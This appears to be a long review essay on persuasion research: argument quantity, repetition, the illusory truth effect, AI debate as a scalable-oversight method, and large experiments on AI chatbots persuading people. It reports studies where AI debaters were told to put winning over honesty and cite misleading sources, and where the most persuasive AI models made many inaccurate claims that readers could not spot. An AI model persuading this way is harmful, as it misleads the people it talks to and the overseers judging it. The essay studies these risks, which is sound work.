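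The "top 10" studies are hard to reconcile with this pattern. Their weaker reasons to quit smoking scored 5.79 out of 7 for seriousness, well above the middle of the scale, yet adding them weakened the case. The number of added arguments may matter, since the smokers read eight and Obermaier and Koch's participants read three or four. A fairly good reason may also seem weak when the rest of the case is about heart attacks and cancer.

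The studies also disagree about who penalizes weak arguments. According to the ELM, it should mainly be people who are thinking hard. Weaver, Hock and Garcia found that readers with a high need for cognition had stronger intentions to exercise after reading three reasons than after ten (4.99 against 3.66), while those with a low need for cognition showed no reliable difference, though the main analysis included only 54 people. Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012), in *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming*, found that a small dose of negative information could make a product more appealing when people processed the information without effort. But Obermaier and Koch chose unfamiliar topics that mattered little to their participants, and weak arguments still made the case less persuasive.

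The length of the arguments might partly explain this. Most of Obermaier and Koch's arguments were one sentence long, and Kruglanski and Thompson found that uninvolved students did respond to the quality of one-sentence arguments. Even a reader who makes little effort can see that a free video is a poor reason to have a medical examination. Weakness would be harder to notice in long, technical arguments, so a debater might lose less by adding them.

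## Whether careful thought protects a judge

In experiments, careful thought protects a judge against a long list less than it would if people counted arguments only when they weren't thinking hard. Careful readers respond more to the content of the arguments, but this can make a long list more persuasive to them, and a weak argument may still gain a little from being familiar.

### More arguments for careful readers

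Chaiken's 1980 experiment seems to contradict Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 experiment. Her involved students, who expected to discuss the transcript's topic, changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two. The number of arguments made no significant difference among the uninvolved students, who expected to discuss something else.

Chaiken also varied how likable the speaker was. Before giving his arguments, the speaker told the interviewer either that he enjoyed working with undergraduates, who were responsible and mature, or that he didn't enjoy it, because they were irresponsible and immature. The analysis included 183 students. The table gives their average change of opinion on the 15-point scale, relative to students who had read about the other topic.

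| Involvement | Likable, six arguments | Likable, two arguments | Unlikable, six arguments | Unlikable, two arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2.79 | 2.20 | 3.28 | 0.48 |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.98 | 1.41 | 0.95 |

The four extra arguments moved involved students about 1.7 points further and uninvolved students about 0.8 points further, averaged over the two speakers. Only the first difference was significant, but the two differences did not differ significantly from each other (*p* = .24), so the experiment doesn't establish that the number of arguments matters more to involved people. Most of the effect among involved students came from those who read the unlikable speaker. With the likable speaker, the extra arguments made more difference to the uninvolved students. Each average comes from only 20 to 26 people, so this pattern is weak evidence.

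The results for involved students are consistent with the 1984 experiment, in which involved students also agreed more with nine strong arguments than with three. If Chaiken's arguments were fairly good, careful readers of the longer transcript would have found more reasons to agree. This is an inference, because she doesn't report a pretest of the arguments' strength, but her other measures fit it. Involved students spent longer reading than uninvolved students and recalled more arguments (2.40 on average, compared with 1.98). Their opinion change was also more strongly correlated with their favourable thoughts about the message (.41, compared with .20 among uninvolved students).

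Uninvolved students may have paid less attention to the number of arguments because it was easier to judge by how likable the speaker was. They had just read a man praising or insulting people like them, and six arguments is not an especially long list. The likable speaker changed their opinions by 2.59 points and the unlikable one by 1.18.

In Chaiken's second experiment, eighty students at the University of Toronto read either one argument for a trimester system from a likable speaker or five from an unlikable one. Uninvolved students changed their opinions by 4.68 points after the single argument and by 2.18 after the five. Involved students changed slightly more after the five arguments (3.73 points versus 2.78), but the difference wasn't significant. The number of arguments and the speaker's likability changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Still, a long list of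 arguments doesn't seem to help a speaker much if the audience is uninvolved and dislikes the speaker.

*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) compared three arguments with nine and raised involvement by letting some students vote on the questions in their own final exam. These students reported being more involved, but neither involvement nor the number of arguments significantly affected any other measure, and the two did not interact.

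The arguments turned out to be of moderate quality, so the ELM could explain the result for involved students, who may have liked some of the extra arguments and disliked others. It is harder to explain why nine arguments didn't impress the uninvolved students. According to the study's abstract, mentioning a final exam question may have made everyone more diligent. That is possible, but it is an explanation after the fact.

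Careful thought protects the bridge judge mainly against arguments that look weak when she examines them. Friedrich and colleagues found that such arguments can reduce the effect of strong ones on involved readers. A debater with twenty plausible arguments may do better with a careful judge than with a careless one, because the careful judge will take in more of them. Her care won't necessarily expose arguments that rest on false claims that sound reasonable.

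### Hearing the same message again

Repetition makes a message more familiar and gives people another chance to think about it. Cacioppo and Petty, who were interested mainly in the second effect, published an experiment in 1979 in which people heard a message either once or three times. Those who heard it three times agreed with it more and thought of fewer counterarguments, according to Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004), in *The Effects of Personal Relevance and Repetition on Persuasive Processing*. A summary of the 1979 paper, *Repeated Messages*, adds that unfavourable thoughts became more common again at high levels of repetition, apparently because people grew bored or resentful. The number of arguments people could recall had almost no relation to how much their attitudes changed, so repetition didn't persuade people just by helping them remember the case.

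In 1989, Cacioppo and Petty compared strong and weak messages. Students listened to a case for final-year exams, supposedly to rate the sound quality of the tape. The strong version was only marginally more persuasive than the weak one after one hearing, but clearly more persuasive after three. Repetition seems to have helped these students notice how good or bad the arguments were.

Teresa Garcia-Marques and Diane Mackie found the opposite in 2001 with a message against government controls on the pollution that causes acid rain. People who heard it once were more persuaded by strong arguments than by weak ones, but people who heard it more than once were equally persuaded by both. This also happened when the first hearing was only background noise during another task. Garcia-Marques and Mackie suggest that familiarity signals that a message needs no further analysis.

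Claypool and colleagues, who included both of these researchers, suspected that the students in the 1989 study cared more about their topic. They repeated that study's procedure with 85 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. To make the tape seem relevant, they told some students that a faculty committee had made it to discuss a change the university was considering. They told the others that high school students had made it for a psychology experiment.

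Three hearings made the high-relevance group distinguish more sharply between strong and weak arguments, and made the low-relevance group stop distinguishing between them. This explains the conflicting results. Oddly, though, only the low-relevance group showed a significant preference for strong arguments after a single hearing. Claypool and colleagues think the high-relevance group may have needed more than one hearing because the tape ran at conversational speed.

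Their second experiment, with 63 students, supported only half of the pattern. The first hearing was again in the background, and everyone then read the message on a screen. Repetition made uninvolved students less sensitive to the strength of the arguments, but it did not reliably change the responses of involved students. With about eight students in each condition, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect.

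People's existing beliefs may matter too. In a study by So and Song, 845 people repeatedly saw messages about limiting climate change. The effect depended on their prior views, and repetition made the messages more persuasive to those who already favoured the position. A judge who leans towards reopening the bridge might therefore be more open to hearing the case for it again than one who leans against it.

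### Whether weak arguments gain from familiarity

In these studies, people heard a whole message again. Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques, in *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments* (2009), looked at the repetition of individual arguments, which is closer to a debater returning to a favourite point. They expected familiarity to raise agreement automatically and careful thought to counteract this effect when an argument was weak.

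Their first experiment had 39 participants, all women studying at Santa Barbara. Half heard that their own university was considering compulsory exams, and half heard that Miami University was. They read either strong or weak arguments for the exams, for six seconds each. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with four arguments they had seen once and four new ones.

Among students with little reason to care, repetition raised average agreement from 3.78 for new arguments to 4.57 for repeated ones, and the gain was similar for strong and weak arguments. Among students whose own university was considering the exams, repetition raised agreement with strong arguments from 4.32 to 5.17 but did not significantly change agreement with weak ones, which was 3.34 for new arguments and 3.20 for repeated ones.

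This result is what we would expect if careful thought protects people from repetition, but a study of 39 people is weak evidence that it does. The comparison depends on how three factors combine, and each combination of involvement and argument strength had only about ten people. It is also unclear whether the involved students were thinking harder, because they rated strong arguments 1.47 points above weak ones on average, compared with 1.67 points for the uninvolved students.

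In the second experiment, 52 students each read both strong and weak arguments. This time, involvement made students more sensitive to quality. Repetition again made both kinds of argument more persuasive to uninvolved students, whose average agreement rose from 3.37 to 3.84 on a six-point scale. Involved students agreed more with repeated strong arguments (4.15, compared with 3.85 for new ones) but not significantly more with repeated weak ones (3.21, compared with 3.11). In both experiments, the test of the full pattern gave a *p*-value just under .05, so neither result is secure on its own.

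Moons and colleagues also tried to separate the influence of content from that of familiarity. Their model uses two probabilities. *C* is the chance that a person judges an argument by its content, accepting it if it is strong and rejecting it if it is weak. *F* is the chance that she accepts it anyway when she doesn't judge by content, for example because it feels familiar. Then

chance of accepting a strong argument = *C* + (1 − *C*) × *F*

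chance of accepting a weak argument = (1 − *C*) × *F*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *C*, and the second line then gives *F*. *C* averaged 0.16 for uninvolved students and 0.32 for involved ones, while *F* averaged 0.56 for new arguments and 0.67 for repeated ones. Involvement had no reliable effect on *F*.

With these averages, repetition would raise the chance of accepting a weak argument from 47% to 56% for an uninvolved student and from 38% to 46% for an involved one. Involvement doubles the use of content but reduces the gain from repetition by only about a fifth. The equations also give strong and weak arguments the same gain from a higher *F*, so familiarity alone can't explain why only the strong ones gained among involved students. Either repetition also helped those students judge the content, or the gain for weak arguments was too small to detect with 52 people.

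The third experiment supports the idea that thought weakens the influence of familiarity without removing it. Its 83 students said whether they agreed with each of 60 arguments, paused for a minute and then judged them all again. In this experiment, an argument counted as weak if the student had rejected it in the first round. In the second round, uninvolved students gave a favourable answer to 28% of the arguments they had rejected, compared with 17% for involved students. The two groups were almost equally likely to stay with arguments they had accepted (78% and 79%), so the uninvolved students weren't just answering at random more often.

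Moons and colleagues then used half of each student's answers to estimate *C* and *F*, and tested how well these estimates predicted the other half. A higher *F* went with more favourable answers about weak arguments. This relationship was stronger among students who relied less on content (a standardized coefficient of 0.65, compared with 0.29), but it was statistically significant in both groups. The experiment contained no new arguments, so it can't show how much of the change was due to repetition.

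### Judging whether a claim is true

There is much more research on single claims. Ye and colleagues combined 366 effects from 182 studies with 31,184 participants, and estimated the illusory truth effect at *g* = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). They excluded studies that showed a statement several times before the test, so this is the effect of one earlier exposure. In 2010, Alice Dechêne and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 51 studies that found a *d* of 0.53 for repeated statements compared with new ones. Ye and colleagues made the same comparison but also adjusted for signs of publication bias.

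The adjustment addresses a problem with small studies, whose results vary more by chance. If journals mainly publish significant results, a small study is most likely to appear in print when chance has inflated its effect. Ye and colleagues found that less precise studies did tend to report larger effects. They therefore fitted a model of the form

reported effect = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (standard error)²

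and used *b*₀, the effect it predicts for a study so large that its standard error is zero. For example, if *b*₁ were 3, the model would assume that a study with a standard error of 0.2 overstated the effect by 0.12, and that a study with a standard error of 0.05 overstated it by less than 0.01.

The first version of the paper had no such correction. In the published *Peer Review File*, the statistical reviewer warned that its estimates were probably inflated and rejected the explanation that the method couldn't handle several effects from one study. The correction is approximate. It becomes less accurate when effects vary a lot between studies, as they do here, and small studies can show larger effects for reasons other than publication bias. Ye and colleagues also had to estimate many missing standard deviations and correlations, and the overall effect ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending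 on the values they filled in.

The effect also varies widely around this average. In the main analysis, the estimated variance of the true effects was 0.071 within studies and 0.131 between them. Together these give a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a fifth of them are below zero, and in those cases repetition makes statements seem less true. Some of this variation may be an artefact of converting different scales into a common unit. Much of it seems to depend on what people did when they first encountered the statement.

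| First exposure | Effect of repetition (*g*) | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| People judged whether the statement was true | 0.10 | 78 |
| People did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 213 |
| People only read or listened | 0.47 | 73 |
| Warning that some statements were false | 0.34 | 163 |
| No warning | 0.44 | 41 |
| Cue that the statement was false | −0.18 | 40 |
| Cue that the statement was true | 0.70 | 33 |
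| No cue about truth | 0.43 | 287 |

When people judged the truth of statements at first exposure, most of the effect of repetition disappeared, and the remaining 0.10 was not significantly different from zero. General warnings made no reliable difference, whether people received them before the first exposure or before the test. Cues that a particular statement was false reversed the effect, so people rated those statements as less true than new ones.

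The finding about warnings is tentative. For 162 of the 366 effects, Ye and colleagues couldn't establish whether people had been warned before the first exposure. They also note that Madeline Jalbert and colleagues found in 2020 that such warnings did reduce the effect. Asking people whether a statement is true may itself act as a warning, in which case an explicit warning would add little.

The cues for falsity also varied widely. They included a label on the statement, a phrase such as "it is unlikely that", information that the source was unreliable, and feedback after people had given an answer. The effect was −1.12 when people received feedback after a delay, but 0.04 when they saw only a label. Those estimates come from seven and five effects, respectively, so the ranking is tentative. All of these cues require someone to already have a reason to think the statement is false.

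More generally, researchers did not randomly assign studies to procedures, so studies that asked for truth judgments may also have used different statements, delays or participants. The averages in the table do not adjust for such differences. The effect was still smaller after truth judgments and after cues for falsity in a second analysis, which adjusted for the other features that Ye and colleagues had recorded. But that analysis could not adjust for unrecorded features, and it had too little data to test how features combine.

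Experiments that change only the first task are therefore a useful check. Bell and colleagues ran two, both using the same statements about products from invented brands. Some statements were labelled as advertising, some as the results of scientific studies, and the rest had no label. In the first experiment, 527 people read 60 statements, solved a few arithmetic problems, and then rated how true those statements and 60 new ones were. They rated the repeated statements as truer. Their ratings did not differ significantly between statements labelled as advertising and those labelled as scientific results.

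In the second experiment, 519 people rated the truth of each statement when they first saw it. At the test, they rated repeated and new statements as about equally true. Statements from advertisements now received slightly lower ratings than other repeated statements. Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes remembered their first rating and used it instead of relying on how easy the statement felt. The researchers recruited readers and judges separately instead of assigning people to the two groups at random, but both groups came from the same online panel and followed otherwise identical procedures.

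The brands in the second experiment were invented, so nobody could have known which statements were true. Judging the statements stopped repetition from making them more credible, but it could not have made the first judgments more accurate. If the bridge judge wrongly decides that a claim is true when she first hears it, remembering that decision could preserve the mistake.

The protection may not last long either. Bell and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder in which the illusory truth effect returned when people were tested a week after judging the statements. If a judge has to deliberate days after a debate, writing down her verdicts might help, since she wouldn't have to remember them.

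### Caring about the answer and being able to check it

The bridge judge may care about the answer and still be unable to examine a technical argument about metal fatigue. Petty and Cacioppo note in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that people in that position may have to rely on simple cues, such as the speaker's credibility.

Wanting to be right is not enough to prevent the illusory truth effect. Ye and colleagues note that it has persisted even when researchers rewarded people for accuracy. They also found no sign in their meta-analysis that more time to read a claim helps. The effect was somewhat larger when people first saw each statement for more than five seconds (0.48) than for five seconds or less (0.39), though that difference was not significant in every version of the analysis. The time people had at the test made no reliable difference.

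Time to check claims is more useful. If the bridge judge checked ten random claims instead of five, her chance of missing all four false ones would fall from 28% to about 4%. Careful reading could also help her choose what to check. If she can narrow the twenty claims to eight that include all four false ones, two random checks among those eight would miss every false claim 21% of the time, compared with 63% if she chose from the whole list. This works only if the false claims look more doubtful than the true ones, which a skilled debater will try to prevent.

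## Whether an opponent's reply protects a judge

An opponent who knows the bridge well could tell the judge which of the twenty claims to doubt. In most of the experiments so far, nobody answered the message, so people had to find its weak points themselves. A reply that shows a claim is false might also work like the cues that reversed the effect of repetition in the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues. But a reply can only help if the opponent finds the false claims and the judge believes him over the other side.

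### Both sides of a mock trial

In a 1974 mock-jury study by Calder, Insko and Yandell, jurors read both sides' arguments, and extra arguments helped whichever side gave them. Hearing from an opponent therefore doesn't necessarily cancel the effect of the number of arguments.

Geiger (2004), in *Persuasive Strategies and Closing Arguments in a Trial Setting*, instead summarizes the study as finding that too many arguments confuse jurors. Both accounts could be right, because a juror who loses track of the arguments may have little to judge by except how many there seemed to be.

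The study doesn't isolate the effect of a reply, though. A defence argument can move a juror back toward the defence just by giving her something to weigh against the prosecution's case, even if it answers nothing the prosecution said. To measure the effect of a reply, we would want to compare two defence cases with the same number of arguments, only one of which rebuts the prosecution.

Research on "two-sided" messages is closer to a judge's situation in that the audience hears both sides, but the same speaker presents them. *The Communication*, in Foundations of Communication Theory, describes a wartime study by Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield in which two groups of 214 soldiers each received a message about how soon the war with Japan would end. One message contained only supporting arguments, and the other also included opposing ones. A speaker who raises objections to his own case can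 choose the ones he finds easiest to answer, whereas an opponent would choose the hardest.

### Early experiments with AI debate

AI researchers have tested the value of an opponent by comparing debate with consultancy. In the first experiments, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about long passages of text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found debate more helpful when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker models judge, and human judges of these debates were up to 88% accurate.

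An opponent can help a judge by bringing up what the other side leaves out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the human judges' mistakes in Michael's consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

The benefit was smaller when the judge could already see everything relevant. In a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone on tasks of this kind, such as mathematics and coding. So some of the earlier benefit probably came from judges learning new facts rather than assessing the arguments better. The bridge judge can check only five claims, so she is closer to the judges who couldn't see the text.

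### Disputed claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate would still help people who already had strong opinions. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The debaters and consultants were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers told them to put winning ahead of honesty and let them cite both accurate and misleading web sources, which the judges couldn't look up. Judges gave a verdict before and after three rounds in which they could ask questions.

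Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after). There were 448 sessions of each kind. The consultant argued for the wrong answer in about half of its sessions, so the published results are clearer when grouped by the answer it defended.

| What the judge heard | All judges right | Mainstream judges right | Sceptical judges right |
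|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| One adviser defending the right answer | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| One adviser defending the wrong answer | 37% | 29% | 47% |

Judges tended to go along with a lone adviser, whichever answer it defended. An opponent protected them from a wrong adviser but also cost them some of the benefit of a right one. If *p* is the share of cases in which the adviser is right, and judges respond as they did here, the two methods are equally good when

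84*p* + 37(1 − *p*) = 70

which gives a *p* of about 0.70. A judge whose adviser is right more often than that would do better without the opponent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, make a related point, that consultancy can look artificially weak when researchers force the consultant to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen. The bridge judge has no way of knowing how often a lone adviser would be right, and if he has a stake in reopening the bridge, she has reason to want an opponent.

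The sceptical judges in the table believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Compared with consultancy, debate helped mainstream judges by 15.2 percentage points but sceptical judges by only 4.7, and the 4.7-point benefit was not significant. Most of the gap between the two groups comes from sessions with a wrong adviser, whom the mainstream judges followed more often. This gap was not significant either (*p* = .13), so it could be due to chance.

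The debate judges may also have been better judges to begin with. Rahman and colleagues chose 51 of them from the 68 people who had already judged consultancies, and preferred those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 had also had some practice. Judges in the two conditions were similarly accurate before they heard the arguments, but that is only weak evidence of how well they weigh arguments.

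It is also unclear how much the opponents helped by refuting the other side's arguments. Two language models rated the transcripts for persuasion strategies. Both detected conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of the debates, but both detected attacks on inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7% to 8%. If these ratings are right, the opponent mostly gave the judge contrary evidence and seldom challenged the other side's reasoning. Someone facing twenty claims about a bridge might then hear a competing list of claims instead of learning which of the twenty are false.

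GPT-4o judged the debates correctly 69.8% of the time, about as often as people did. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues gave it personas based on the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs and showed those personas to the debaters. It was nearly as accurate (77.3%) when the debaters didn't know the persona.

Rahman and colleagues also tested language models, but not people, on 184 claims about climate change. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer again made the judges much less accurate, and debate gave steadier results. GPT-4o's accuracy in debates depended partly on whether the correct debater spoke first, though a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, was less affected by the order. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that the second speaker has an advantage when AI debaters take turns. That advantage could be larger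 if the last speaker could add many new claims, because nobody could answer them.

### Results from 2026

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) later avoided this problem in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by having both debaters write at the same time. They recruited 507 people for five versions of a task about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, among those who had a consultant.

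The rise after debate was statistically significant, but these judges had started below 50%, so a debate that only made them unsure enough to guess would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. Judging from the percentages, this group probably had 92 people, in which case 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Another group's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debates. That gain wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests, but it makes guessing a less likely explanation. Discussing the debates with other people afterwards did not raise accuracy further (62.2%).

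Language models benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also became less accurate after consultancy. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and many of the facts were probably in these models' training data.

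Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at when a language model can make use of an opponent. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They scored the judge on how well it identified both correct and incorrect solutions. Adding a critic improved this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five combinations of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no detectable difference for the other two.

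In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage over the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. An opponent can therefore make a judge less careful if the judge treats the opponent's reply as a substitute for checking. With only five combinations of models, it is hard to say which of these differences mattered most.

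A debate usually contains more argument than a consultancy, so judges might benefit from the extra material rather than the disagreement. Elasky and colleagues tested this on coding problems by adding a second consultant, who independently solved the problem and defended that solution. The second consultant made no reliable difference to the larger of two judges and made the smaller one worse, so more one-sided argument did not replace a critic.

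Further replies didn't help either. Where the critic was useful, judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether they saw the whole debate or only the critic's first statement. But replies may be more valuable while a model is still learning what a judge will accept. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a language model's verdicts to train another model, and found that a third turn was most useful when the judge was weak. Training with a weak judge and three turns gave nearly the same accuracy as training with a stronger judge and two turns.

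Weak judges may also find it hard to follow an argument between two capable opponents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement together. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative procedure, while two stronger judges did slightly better with debate. These figures come from a single pair of advisers, but they suggest that a judge already struggling with twenty claims might not be helped much by a sophisticated rebuttal.

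### When one side makes more claims than the other can answer

All three of the main comparisons limited how much each side could write. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns and told them to use no more than 100 words in each, to keep people's attention. Rahman and colleagues also used three rounds with a word limit for each argument, and they discouraged repetition by telling the AI systems to prefer sources they hadn't already used. Elasky and colleagues gave each side two speeches of limited length. These limits made it hard for a debater to win by writing at great length, so the results show how much an opponent helps when both sides can write similar amounts.

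Even under equal word limits, a debater can make more claims than his opponent can refute, because refuting a claim usually takes longer than making one. Suppose each side has 300 words, as in the debates that Carro and colleagues ran. A debater could make twenty 15-word claims about the bridge. If explaining why a claim is false takes 60 words, his opponent could answer only five.

Five answers are enough if four of the claims are false and the opponent knows which ones. If he knows no more than the judge and has to pick at random, he will do no better than she would with her own five checks, so he only adds a few checks to hers. This fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues that a critic needs to be better than the judge at spotting errors.

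Without a word limit, even an expert opponent could fall behind. If the first debater made eighty claims and sixteen were false, five answers would leave at least eleven false claims unanswered. The judge could treat the opponent's silence about a claim as some evidence that it was true if he had room to answer everything, but as much weaker evidence if he ran out of room, as with the debater who could show only ten inspection results.

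None of these experiments, and apparently no other published one, varied the number of claims while limiting how many the other side could answer. Such an experiment could let the opponent answer five claims while the first debater makes five, twenty or eighty, with the same proportion of them false each time. If judges count unanswered claims in a debater's favour, they should become easier to mislead as the list grows. If they instead treat the claims the opponent shows to be false as a sample of the rest, a long list might not help the debater at all. The 1974 mock trial gives some reason to expect the first result, but its jurors read prepared arguments, and neither side could choose which of the other's claims to attack.

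## What happens when AI systems give people many claims

An AI persuader can make dozens of claims in a short conversation, and several large experiments have measured how this affects people when nobody argues back. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for it, then rated it again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could stop after two turns and still get paid. The persuasive effect is the difference from a control group that had no such conversation.

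### Counting claims

Each model received one of eight prompts, with instructions such as to tell stories or to appeal to the person's moral values. The most effective prompt, which told the model to provide facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told it to be as persuasive as it could.

To see whether the amount of information explained this, the researchers used GPT-4o to list every fact-checkable claim in about 91,000 conversations, and it found 466,769. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87. The measure counts claims rather than arguments, so a good argument that relies on logic alone may add nothing to the total.

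Prompts that produced more claims also produced more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, though the uncertainty range was very wide (0.05 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of attitude change. Across all combinations of model, prompt and training, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. For models that companies such as OpenAI had trained for general use, it explained 75%.

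Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the prompts at random, so we can be confident that asking for facts made the models more persuasive. But the prompt also changed what the models said, so the number of facts may not be the reason. Another of their results suggests that the number was only part of the reason. They trained a separate model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would persuade a person most, and had the chatbot send that one. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points of that increase. The selected replies were probably better in some other way, such as relevance to what the person had just said.

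### Cutting the number of claims

A better test is to make the same AI systems say less. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did this while comparing AI systems with elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. In one condition, the AI had to keep its messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about a minute and a half before replying. Some debaters returned for a second round after two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

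| Persuader | Words per message | Claims per conversation | Effect on attitude (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | about 3 | 8.3 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | about 4.6 | 9.7 |
| AI, limited | 55 | about 12 | about 9.7 |
| AI, unlimited | 294 | about 37 | about 13.8 |

The limits reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5). They changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it is unclear from the experiment which of these mattered. In a separate analysis that included both word count and the number of claims, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. This is some evidence that length isn't the whole explanation, but it is again a correlation.

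The number of claims alone doesn't explain the results in the table. The limited AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better claims or argued each one more effectively.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, report another experiment that reduced the number of claims, this time on conspiracy theories. In 2024 they had found that conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they chose, and that the effect lasted at least two months. They now wanted to know which parts of the conversation were necessary. In the first of two new experiments, 1,290 believers each described a theory and why they found it convincing, and GPT-4 then argued against it.

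Costello and colleagues found that the standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they told the model to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive, it used 588 words instead of 1,226 and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2, and belief fell by 13.8 points. The difference between the two versions was not reliable, but the 95% interval runs from a 1.5-point advantage for the longer version to a 6.9-point advantage for the shorter one.

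We can compare this with the political experiments' predictions. At 0.30 points per claim, losing 8.5 claims should have reduced persuasion by about 2.6 points, which is outside that interval. The 2026 debater experiment implies a lower rate of about 0.17 points per claim (4.2 points for 25 claims), which predicts a loss of about 1.4 points, just inside the interval. People may respond differently on conspiracy theories, so this doesn't refute the political results, but it suggests that a debater who already has eighteen good claims might gain little from another eight.

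Another prompt, which told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, had a much larger effect. Specific empirical claims fell from about 13 per conversation to 0.7, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Costello and colleagues note that Hause Lin and others also found AI canvassers much less persuasive without factual claims, in experiments during the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Chatbots that used such claims moved people by about 10 points in both countries, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*.

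### Accuracy

GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments as more accurate than not. The share was lower where the models were most persuasive. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

In the most persuasive conditions, the models made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16%. People in the most persuasive conditions therefore received between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation. A judge who checked five of the 22 claims at random would find one or two of the inaccurate ones and miss about five.

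This doesn't show that the inaccurate claims were what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, which did not make it more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test is weak. They also found that, for a given total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said that inaccuracy tended to rise with persuasive power in both this study and Lin's, but neither paper reports that inaccurate information persuades better.

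Inaccurate claims don't seem to be less persuasive than accurate ones. In the 2026 experiments with debaters, both were about equally associated with attitude change. People apparently couldn't tell which claims to discount, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation (a correlation of 0.05) to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

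Newer models may be more accurate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, reused the fact-based prompt and 60 of the UK issues with a more recent OpenAI model and 1,500 participants. The model made 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the 2025 experiments, and 95.7% of them were accurate by the same test. Participants' attitudes moved by 12.6 points. This effect size isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which AI had already been persuasive and had no comparison group without a persuasive conversation. But their result shows that a model can persuade people while making many claims, nearly all of them accurate.

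The fact-checkers in these studies rated whether each claim was true, but not how well it supported the conclusion or what the model had left out.

### Conversation and elaboration

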